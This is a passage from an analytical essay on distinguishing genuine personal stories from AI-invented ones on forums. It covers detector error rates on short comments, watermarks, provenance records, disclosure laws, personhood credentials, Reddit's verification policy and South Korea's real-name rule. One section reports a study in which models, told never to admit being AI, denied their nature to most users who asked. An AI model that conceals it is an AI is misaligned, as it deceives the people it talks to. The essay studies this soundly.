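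The final choice also leaves out some options. A reader can trust a stranger on some subjects and suspend judgement on others. A reader can also doubt a story without accusing its author of being a bot, and that accusation causes much of the injustice that worries Sahebi and Formosa.

### Who pays for a false accusation

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape, although the evidence shows that he could not have done it. The jurors wrong Robinson as someone who knows what happened and is telling them.

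Mistaking a real patient for a bot is a testimonial injustice, in Fricker's sense, when prejudice plays a part, as when readers are quicker to suspect some kinds of people than others. If the mistake was reasonable and prejudice played no part, the patient was unlucky. The harm may be just as great, but the blame lies mainly with whoever filled the thread with fakes.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) describes three experiments on whether people suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Participants read press releases by fictional freelancers, whose names and photos suggested different groups, and judged whether AI had written them. Humans had written all the texts, but the researchers had given half of them rare words and wordy phrasing. Participants suspected men more often than women (42% against 35%). The difference between Black and white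 freelancers was not significant. Participants also suspected East Asian freelancers more often than white Americans (42.0% against 35.1%), but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style.

Style therefore mattered more consistently than identity. Regardless of the freelancer's identity, people were less willing to hire someone they suspected of using AI. They rated their likelihood of hiring at around 75 out of 100 if they were sure a human had written the text and about 40 if they were sure AI had. Kadoma and colleagues did not randomly assign suspicion, and a reader who finds a text dull may both suspect AI and decline to hire its author.

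These results don't show how readers react to people who write in a second language. The East Asian freelancers' press releases were in the same polished English as everyone else's, so the experiment tested reactions to names and faces. A real patient with limited English has more reason than most to ask a chatbot for help, and the result may resemble the texts with rare words that drew suspicion. Writing without help may not protect them, because some readers also take grammatical errors as a sign of AI. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that the cues people use are unreliable in general.

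Anonymous survivors of assault or abuse are in a worse position, because they usually cannot disprove an accusation of being a bot without giving up their anonymity, for example by sharing a name, a medical record or a police report. A survivor who sees someone else accused may decide not to post. No experiment described here has measured how often readers falsely accuse survivors, or how many survivors stay silent as a result.

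Even fair readers can disbelieve people with unusual experiences, because a few fakes make up a larger share of the accounts when real ones are rare. A careful reader should therefore doubt rare stories more, although the honest people who tell them have done nothing to deserve it. This doubt does not come from prejudice, so more courteous readers would not solve the problem. Solving it requires someone to check the rare stories or keep the fakes out.

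### How much doubt is right

Readers can be too doubtful even where there are many fakes. In the earlier example with 5% synthetic commenters, one hospital story raises a reader's belief in the claim about the rule from 20% to 34%, although there is only about a 41% chance that the commenter is genuine. A reader can reasonably think the patient is probably invented and still believe the claim a little more than before.

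A reader who decides that the comment is fake should return to the 20% chance of harm they started with. Concluding that the rule is harmless goes too far, because a fake story is evidence against harm only if invented patients are more likely to appear when the claim is false. The minister who points to bots in the thread relies on people to miss this.

Doubt also overshoots when it rests on tidy prose alone, and not on better grounds such as known fakes in the same forum.

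Someone answering a frightened patient cannot wait for proof that the patient is real, and may reasonably do what members of the lymphoma forum did and respond to the need described. Practical advice helps a real patient, and if the patient is invented, the advice has taken a minute to write and may help another reader.

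## Can detection, labels or provenance records separate real stories from invented ones?

None of these can reliably separate real stories from invented ones, because they give evidence about where the words came from, not whether the events happened. Detection software is now very accurate on long texts but less so on comments of a few dozen words, and it flags true stories that AI has polished. Platforms have a better chance of finding groups of accounts that one operator runs. Watermarks, provenance records and labels mostly depend on the cooperation of whoever makes or publishes the text, and someone who invents stories has no reason to cooperate.

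### How well software recognises AI writing

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI tends to choose likelier words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Since 2026, asking a leading chatbot who wrote a text has also worked.

Detection works very well on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

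AI text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. The research group Epoch AI gave AI models five samples of an author's writing and asked for a new piece of about 500 words in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these pieces. For blog posts, which are closest to forum comments, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%.

The hospital comment has 18 words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why that matters. Many detectors average a score over all the words in a passage, and a short passage gives a noisier average, just as ten coin tosses stray further from half heads than a thousand do. Suppose the maker sets a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average score for human writing is the same at every length, the share of human passages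 of n tokens that the detector wrongly flags is:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n ÷ 200))

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The rate is 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50 tokens.

Janga and Zhan then tried a free detector called Binoculars, with a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human passages. It flagged 29% of human passages that were 10 tokens long. Using a separate cut-off for each length brought this rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of 10-token AI passages and 59% of 200-token ones. Janga and Zhan propose that detection software give no verdict when a text is too short.

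Commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included about 160 human passages of under 50 words and matching passages by four AI models. On Amazon reviews of that length, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human texts and missed less than 1% of the AI ones, averaged over the four models. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and missed 8%. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs that worked best for each detector on their own texts, so the rates in a real forum could be worse, though newer versions of the detectors could be better.

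Error rates differ between groups of writers too. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts in Kazakh. Adjusting the cut-offs for text length reduced this to 1.3%, but the detector then missed a third of the AI texts. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, mostly long first-person accounts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The gap is small and the detector is old, but a forum about disability payments would have many autistic members.

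### What a flag means when most comments are genuine

Suppose that people wrote 9,900 of a forum's 10,000 comments and AI accounts wrote the other 100. The table applies the published error rates.

| Detector and kind of text | AI comments caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, reviews under 50 words | 99 | 185 | 35% |
| GPTZero, reviews under 50 words | 92 | 296 | 24% |
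| Pangram, reviews averaging 80 words | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, texts averaging 751 words | 97 | 1 | 99% |

On the shortest comments, about two out of three flags from even the better detector would be wrong, because genuine comments outnumber AI ones by 99 to one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, but only 50 of those were Reddit posts. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of human posts would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 50 right.

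A moderator can make a larger share of the detector's flags correct by checking only the stories that matter to the argument. In the earlier example, if the claim about the rule is true, one genuine commenter in ten has a hospital story, which makes 990 real patients and 100 invented ones. Pangram would flag 99 of the invented patients and 19 of the real ones, so 84% of its flags would be right.

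That calculation assumes that no real patient used a chatbot. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that AI had lightly refined, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. If one real patient in ten had AI tidy up a true story, and Pangram flagged 64% of those stories, it would flag 80 real patients' stories along with the 99 invented ones.

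Detectors can still help to estimate how common AI writing is, provided that someone corrects for their errors. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made such a correction and estimated that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The simplest version of the correction is:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI texts caught − false-positive rate)

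In the forum, Pangram flags 2.8% of short comments, and the formula correctly estimates that AI wrote 1% of them. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1% instead of 1.9%, the estimate would be 1.9%, and if it were 2.8%, the estimate would be zero. The corrected figure also includes true stories that a chatbot polished, so it cannot replace f, the share of commenters who are synthetic.

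### Wording, ideas and events

Desai and colleagues tried to solve the problem of polished stories by judging a text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, separately from its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI the prose, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. If this worked on comments, a moderator could avoid flagging patients who had only asked AI for help with their English. However, the test used texts much longer than comments, and models varied greatly when a person had put an AI's ideas into their own words. Fable attributed 98% of those ideas to AI, and Gemini 4 Argon 30%.

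Even software that never made a mistake about prose or ideas would leave the main question open.

| How the hospital comment came about | Prose | Ideas | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient writes it without help | Human | Human | Yes |
| A patient gives a chatbot notes to write up | AI | Human | Yes |
| Someone makes it up without help | Human | Human | No |
| An operator thinks up the patient and AI writes the comment | AI | Human | No |
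| AI invents the patient and writes the comment | AI | AI | No |

Even software that perfectly identified what AI contributed to a story could not tell whether the AI had worked from a patient's real notes or an operator's invented plot. It could flag only stories that AI both invented and wrote, and an operator can avoid that by writing a one-sentence plot for the AI to expand.

Chatbots that recognise writing can also expose the people who most need anonymity. Without web search, Fable named the right username 69% of the time from a single comment by a very active Reddit user. People who had written little were much safer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum. So a long posting history, which makes a patient's story easier to believe, also makes the patient easier to identify if they tell it under another name.

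### Looking at accounts together

Platforms can look for groups of accounts that act together. The posts of twenty invented patients may differ in style, but their accounts may have registered in the same hour, replied to the same posts in the same order, or voted for one another. Platforms can see registrations, logins and votes that readers cannot.

Combining an account's posts also makes detectors far more accurate. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models impersonate real Reddit and Telegram users in real conversations, then trained detectors on the results. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an AI text above a human one, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 97% on single posts like those it had trained on, but none scored above 72% on single posts from a separate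 set of Twitter accounts.

When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 posts from each Twitter account, one of their detectors reached about 97% there as well. Averaging helps because errors on individual posts partly cancel out. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 posts would cut the noise by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. But the Twitter bots were already identifiable as bots, and they predate the current generation of models, so today's bots would probably be harder to detect.

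An operator can avoid this by giving each persona one post, as the Russian operation Doppelgänger did in October 2026. The platform then has to find what the accounts have in common. Trokhymovych and colleagues analyzed only text, but suggest combining that analysis with posting times and the network of contacts between accounts. They also say nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

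Reddit announced a system of this kind in July 2026. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the company uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account. Its automated systems block 23 million views of spam a day, catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel close to two million inauthentic votes. Cancelling votes matters because operators can buy upvotes for planted stories.

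Engadget reports that Reddit users saw 20% less spam in January to March 2026 than in the previous three months. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reports the same 20% drop, but over a year. Neither article says how much spam Reddit's systems miss or how many honest posts they remove, so the figures cannot show how well those systems work on invented stories.

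Much of the remaining work falls to volunteer moderators. The 15 Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023) had no foolproof detection tool and relied on rules of thumb. Reddit now offers moderators filters for accounts with a poor reputation and for people who return after a ban, according to TechWyse's *Reddit’s AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk*. Reddit itself is mainly concerned with whether a real person is behind an account, and it lets each community set stricter rules on AI.

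Of all the remedies, finding coordinated accounts most increases the value of many stories taken together as evidence. If there is a 10% chance that one campaign wrote all the hospital stories, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10. Suppose a platform's search detects 90% of campaigns and never flags an honest thread. If it finds nothing, the chance that a campaign wrote the stories falls to about 1.1%, and the maximum likelihood ratio rises to 91.

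A search for coordinated posts will also wrongly flag some honest people. If a patients' charity asks its members to tell their stories in the week before a vote, the posts will arrive together on one subject, and may repeat phrases from the charity's email, even though the stories are true. The search will miss a single liar with one account, who leaves no such pattern.

### Watermarks and provenance records

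A text watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's choice of words. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before it picks each token. It slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

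Janga and Zhan point out that watermark tests, like other detectors, are less reliable on short texts. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the green share of the output to 70%. A watermarked 200-token comment would contain about 140 green tokens, and fewer than one in 100 million human comments of that length would have at least as many. The hospital comment has about 20 tokens, so with a watermark it would contain about 14 green ones, and 6% of human comments of that length would have at least as many.

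Operators can also avoid watermarks by running a model without one on their own computer, or by having a second model rewrite the text. A missing watermark is therefore very little evidence that a person wrote a comment. Nor would a watermark show that a story is false, since a real patient's story would carry one too if a watermarked model had polished it. Chambers and Kelley note that OpenAI has held back a text watermark, saying it did not want to stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

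A provenance record is data attached to a piece of content that states where it came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a photograph it works like this:

1. The camera writes a record of the device, the time and other details.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
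3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Each editing program that supports the standard adds a signed record of its changes.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures.

Provenance records work badly for plain text. A photograph is a file with room for extra data, whereas a forum comment is a string of characters that people copy, quote and retype. Software can hide a record in invisible characters, but many sites strip these out, and retyping always loses them. A record attached to text would also prove less than one attached to a photograph. A signed photograph is some evidence about a scene, because a camera has to be pointed at something, although people can photograph a staged scene or a screen. A record of typing shows only that somebody pressed the keys, so someone who retyped a chatbot's invented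 patient story would get the same record as a real patient typing their own.

Signatures would be more useful on documents that support a story. If the benefits agency signed its letters digitally, a patient could post the letter that stopped the payments and anyone could check that it was authentic. This would test the events themselves, but only against the agency's account of them. The patient would also have to post their name and details of their disability, unless they could hide those parts without invalidating the signature.

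### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Companies whose systems generate text or images must mark the output in machine-readable form, unless the system only helps with standard editing. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

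The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, granted one extension to Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to begin marking their output, while newer ones had to do so from the start, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The extension did not cover the disclosure duties for those who publish AI text. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

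It is unclear whether an anonymous forum comment counts as text that informs the public. A lobby group could also claim that an employee had reviewed each invented patient's story, although it would have to accept responsibility for those stories. The marks would disappear after a little copying and pasting. The law would mainly help by giving authorities grounds to fine such a group once somebody has exposed it.

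American rules are narrower. California's BOT Act, in effect since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it does not cover a campaigner who pastes in AI comments by hand. It also does not apply where no sale or election is involved, which may be the case in an argument about a benefits rule. Utah and Maine have since passed laws about chatbots that deal with consumers.

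The US ban on fake reviews comes closest to addressing invented experience. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024, businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews or testimonials by people who do not exist or who never used the product, whether or not AI wrote them. The rule depends on whether the experience was real, which is the right test for a personal story. But it covers only products, services and businesses, so it doesn't prohibit inventing a victim of a government policy.

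### Asking an account whether it is AI

If disclosure laws worked, a reader could ask the hospital commenter whether it was an AI. *RealityTest*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models would say they were AI when asked directly. The models played roles such as a customer service agent or a companion, and the questions came from real people. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did.

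An instruction never to admit to being AI cut the rate at which models admitted it to between 3% and 27%, even though the researchers tried it only on the models that had been the most honest. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to play to below 5%. Someone running invented patients will surely add such an instruction or answer the question themselves. Since a real patient will hardly ever claim to be AI, not admitting it is at most about 1.4 times as likely from a real patient as from a model with this instruction, and the ratio is closer to 1 for the models that hide best. Only 31% of the people who wrote questions for the study asked directly.

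### When some stories carry a label

AI labels do not seem to make arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Labels might reduce persuasion more for personal stories, which the study did not test, because readers can judge an argument on its merits, but a story loses its point if nobody lived it.

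The wording of a label also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Neither kind of label fits a patient's true story that a chatbot has put into words, and even an honest "AI generated" label would make readers trust the patient somewhat less.

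Labels also change how people judge unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after someone has explained the labelling policy to them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels on images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims that came with labelled images.

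Readers may be right or wrong to trust unlabelled stories more, depending on who applies the labels. Suppose a thread has 70 real stories and 30 invented ones. If moderators find and label 15 of the invented stories, 15 of the remaining 85 are invented, or 18%, and readers are right to trust the unlabelled stories a little more than before. Now suppose the forum relies on people to label their own posts. Twenty real patients label their true stories because a chatbot helped them, and the operator behind the invented stories labels none. Then 30 of the 80 unlabelled stories are invented, or 38%, so readers should trust them less than they did before the forum had labels.

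## Does proving that a person is behind the account help?

Proving that a person is behind each account helps against an operator who runs many accounts, but it does little about a real person who posts one invented story. Limiting each person to one account can make it slow and expensive to assemble a crowd of invented patients. The limit doesn't show whether anyone behind those accounts was ever in hospital, and the checks may drive away people whose stories are true.

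### What each check shows

| Who the check shows is there | Example | What an operator with twenty invented patients still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A human | A passkey | One person willing to touch a screen twenty times |
| A distinct human | A personhood credential, such as World ID | Twenty people, who may be paid |
| A named human | Government ID | Twenty people who will let the checker see their names |
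| A human who had the experience | Moderators who look at documents, a shop's record of a sale, a reporter's interview | Forged records or a careless checker |

A passkey is a login key that works only when someone unlocks a device, for example with a fingerprint or a face. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said this "proves there's a person there", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). But one person can unlock a device to log in to any number of accounts.

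A name adds accountability because a liar's reputation suffers if someone exposes the story. Hume thought that fear of exposure kept witnesses honest. But a name does not show that a story is true, for example that the person telling it was ever in hospital.

Only the last kind of check tests whether the event happened. On r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives, moderators ask for proof and accept it in private. A reporter can read the agency's letter and then publish the patient's account without a name. Readers and the patient then both have to trust the moderator or reporter. Each story takes time to check, so nobody can check a whole site this way.

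### How a credential counts people without naming them

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without saying who. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for such a system. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can connect what the holder does on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. In outline, it works like this:

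1. An issuer, such as a tax authority, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. The check relies on something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person, because AI systems cannot turn up at an office.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true ("this phone holds a valid credential") that reveals nothing else.
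4. The phone also produces a pseudonym for that forum. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym there, so the forum can refuse a second account. On any other forum the credential gives a different pseudonym.
5. The credential expires, or the holder has to prove from time to time that it is still theirs.

The forum still has to find out that someone invented a patient, but once it bans that person, they can't come back under a new name. This removes the easy fresh start that makes communities distrust newcomers.

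The limit applies per issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one could shut people out or misuse what it knows about them. A determined person could therefore open up to five accounts on a forum that accepts five issuers, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

The best-known working example is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it* quotes the company's count of 18 million people scanned and 150 million uses. Even if everyone with a World ID visited Reddit every day, they would be about 15% of the 121.4 million daily users it had at the end of 2025. Much of the recent use has been outside forums. Biometric Update's *World ID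 keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as credentials expand* describes reserved seats in Guatemala that only World ID holders could buy, and in October 2026 World began offering businesses a badge for people on Zoom calls.

Regulators have objected to how World recruits people. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent, and that the Philippine privacy commission told it to stop for a similar reason. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

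The European Union is taking another route. By the end of December 2026 every member state must offer residents a free digital wallet that holds a state-issued identity record, one per person. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a way to turn that record into anonymous proofs. The wallet presents the record to a single issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser spends one token when it opens a session on a site, and the site learns only that a trusted issuer signed it. If a site accepts several issuers, the number of visitors one person can pretend to be there in a given period is at most:

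k₁ + k₂ + … (the number of tokens each accepted issuer gives per period)

Porcelli points out that people could get around this limit. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet supplies, and the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another, so they could keep collecting new batches of tokens. The EU's technical documents call for a pseudonym that would prevent this, but no wallet offers one yet. Porcelli also notes that the scheme verifies people, not what they write.

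Patients who post a letter digitally signed by the benefits agency reveal their names. The same technology could in principle also let them prove to the forum that they have such a letter without revealing who they are. World's app already lets people load official documents and prove facts from them. But a letter that says only "missed appointment" would still not mention the hospital.

### What Reddit did in March 2026

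Reddit announced its own policy on 25 March 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Permitted bots now carry an "App" label on their profiles. The label has two versions, one for software built with Reddit's own tools and one for other automated accounts (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

Reddit asks an account to prove that a human is behind it only if the account behaves like a machine, for instance by posting very fast. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes the company as saying that these checks "will be rare and will not apply to most users". An account that fails may face restrictions. Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID, and Huffman spoke warmly of World ID. He ranked government ID as the least private and least preferred option, to be used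 only where the law requires it, according to PPC Land (2026).

The policy does not restrict AI writing. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". The policy therefore permits posts from a patient who asked a chatbot for help with the wording, as well as posts from a real person who asked one to invent a patient.

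Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher was behind each one. That is true of a passkey check. A limit of one account per person would have been a bigger obstacle to a team that ran 34 accounts, but Reddit lets people have several.

There is little evidence yet of what the policy has achieved. Reddit does not appear to have published how many accounts it has asked to verify, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to real people. It later reported a 20% fall in spam, but that figure covers January to March 2026, and the policy came in during the last week of March. Sellers were still advertising accounts in November. Novaknown found no report of Reddit removing an influence operation between 2024 and 2026, although X suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, Russia and China in October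 2026 alone. Reddit may have had less to remove or may have missed more.

At the end of October, Huffman said that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). A login shows only that a visitor has an account, and accounts are easy to create. But requiring one may put off people who want to read about an illness or an assault without leaving a trace.

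If a site verifies only some accounts, it matters how those accounts are chosen. Reddit plans to treat users' reports, including comments that call someone a bot, as a reason for suspicion. PPC Land reports that users warned people could use this to target unpopular opinions. Supporters of the reassessment rule could report every patient in the thread, and the real patients would have to prove they are human while ill. One user said she lost her Instagram account to a false flag and couldn't get it back even after sending videos of herself.

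Something similar happened on Twitter in 2018. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) found that the company had restricted accounts that seemed to belong to real people with no link to Russia, including a Brazilian marketer. Some accounts that looked fake stayed active. Twitter seemed to have relied on a list of suspicious accounts from Reddit and done little checking of its own.

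### The hospital thread with checks

In the earlier calculation, a genuine commenter tells the hospital story with probability 0.10 if the rule regularly costs patients money and 0.02 if it doesn't, and synthetic accounts always tell it. Suppose verification cuts the share of synthetic accounts from 20% to 1%. Some real patients will not verify, so they will not tell their stories.

| Checks | Synthetic share | Real patients who still tell their story | Likelihood ratio of one story | Belief after one story, starting from 20% |
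|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | All | 1.30 | 24% |
| Checks that put nobody off | 1% | All | 3.66 | 48% |
| Checks that silence half | 1% | Half | 2.99 | 43% |
| Checks that silence nine in ten | 1% | One in ten | 1.66 | 29% |

When checks keep real patients from posting, the ratio falls because the remaining fakes make up a larger share of the stories. But the checks would have to keep out about 96% of the real patients before a single story became less informative than it is in the unchecked thread.

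A reader of the whole thread loses more, because there are also fewer stories to read. The logarithms of independent commenters' likelihood ratios can be added to measure their combined evidence. With these numbers, a thread of a given size provides less evidence on average when the claim is true if checks silence more than about 72% of the patients, and more if they silence fewer.

That result assumes that readers know how many people the checks have silenced. Suppose 400 people comment, 1% of the accounts are synthetic, the rule does cost patients money, and the checks keep half of the patients silent. About 24 commenters will tell the story. A reader who knows about the silence will find this very strong evidence for the claim, unless a single campaign might have written the stories. A reader who doesn't know will expect about 44 stories if the claim is true and 12 if it is false. For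 that reader, 24 stories have a likelihood ratio of about 0.41, which lowers belief in the true claim from 20% to 9%. The minister could accurately say that few people complained after the forum removed the bots.

Limiting each person to one account mainly strengthens the evidence from many stories taken together. If having to find a different person for every account cut the chance that a single campaign was behind all the stories from 10% to 2%, their maximum combined likelihood ratio would rise from 10 to 50.

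### People for rent

That argument fails if people hand over their credentials. The clearest evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that tried to limit each person to one account. Every one to three weeks, its members logged in at the same time and solved six picture puzzles in two minutes, so hardly anyone could do it for more than one account. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report that no bots got through between August 2019 and May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

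Idena's weakness was that people could sell control of their verified accounts. The network paid verified members in its own currency, and operators whom the paper calls "puppeteers" gave people a share of this money to solve the puzzles and hand over the keys to their accounts. Members earned between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work. Twenty-three operators, fewer than 0.6% of the separate parties on the network, controlled at least 40% of the accounts by May 2022, and three of them controlled about 19%.

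Idena had tried to prevent this by locking away a fifth of each member's earnings, which the member could withdraw at any time by giving up the account. A buyer therefore risked paying for an account that the seller could close right after the sale. This discouraged outright sales, but the puppeteers avoided the risk by keeping the sellers on and paying them regularly.

World IDs have been on sale too. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* mentions allegations that dealers persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their IDs. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* cites a Chinese publication's report of prices as low as $30. At that price, twenty identities cost $600, which is fifty times what twenty planted comments with votes cost on Reddit without such a check. That is still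 a small amount for an industry group that spent $4.2 million on fake comments about net neutrality.

World addresses this by checking the face again. On Zoom, its software compares the image from the Orb, a new selfie and the video from the call, and the badge then lasts 24 hours unless the employer extends it. A forum that used such a check would force an operator to keep the seller available, which would raise the price. But a seller willing to do a daily face check could also paste in comments the operator supplies.

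Some campaigns could use their own staff instead of renting people. The Chinese government's fabricated posts came largely from its own employees, often on their ordinary accounts, and they would pass every check, including government ID. A lobby group with twenty staff could also have them post fabricated stories.

Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person can post misleading AI-written material, but argue that it will not spread far without other accounts to amplify it. This argument works well for viral posts but poorly for the disability thread, where a single invented patient who replies to an undecided reader may be enough to sway them. A credential does almost nothing to prevent this, and the word "verified" next to the name may even make the invented story more believable.

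### What South Korea's rule did

The largest test of identity checks on ordinary debate took place in South Korea. From July 2007, the law required big websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, usually by their national resident number. People could still post under a nickname. The rule first covered sites with several hundred thousand daily visitors, and in 2009 the government extended it to those with more than 100,000. Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of complying.

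The Korean law was meant to reduce abuse, but its effect was small. The Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of posts in 2007 and about 13% a year later. A Seoul National University study of one bulletin board found that far fewer people posted there after the rule, while slander fell only slightly. Daegon Cho's 2011 analysis of another forum found more favorable results: participation dropped at first but recovered, and abusive language became less common overall. Both studies may be right, since they looked at different sites. Neither measured false personal stories or examined which people had stopped posting.

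The rule also did not keep sockpuppets out. South Korea's spy agency admitted in 2017 that it had paid up to 30 teams to sway opinion online for more than two years before the December 2012 presidential election. The rule was in force for most of that time.

The rule also created a risk for the people who complied. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It held that the restriction on anonymous speech was disproportionate, since illegal posts had not clearly declined and users had moved to foreign sites.

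A personhood credential avoids the worst of this, because the forum never holds a name that hackers could steal. But Adler and colleagues expect some of the same fear, because people may not believe that their posts are untraceable. A patient who depends on the state for money might hesitate to criticise it using a credential it issued. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, and about 850 million people have no official identity document. Where most users have verified, readers may discount those who haven't, whatever their reasons. Survivors, who already face suspicion, would then also be doubted if they stayed unverified.

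Nobody has measured what share of people with a true and painful story would withhold it if a forum asked for a credential. The 50% in the calculation is a guess, and the Korean figures cannot replace it, because they cover all kinds of comments and involve a much more intrusive check.

### Changing the forum instead

A forum can also change what it asks of stories, or who tells them and to whom.

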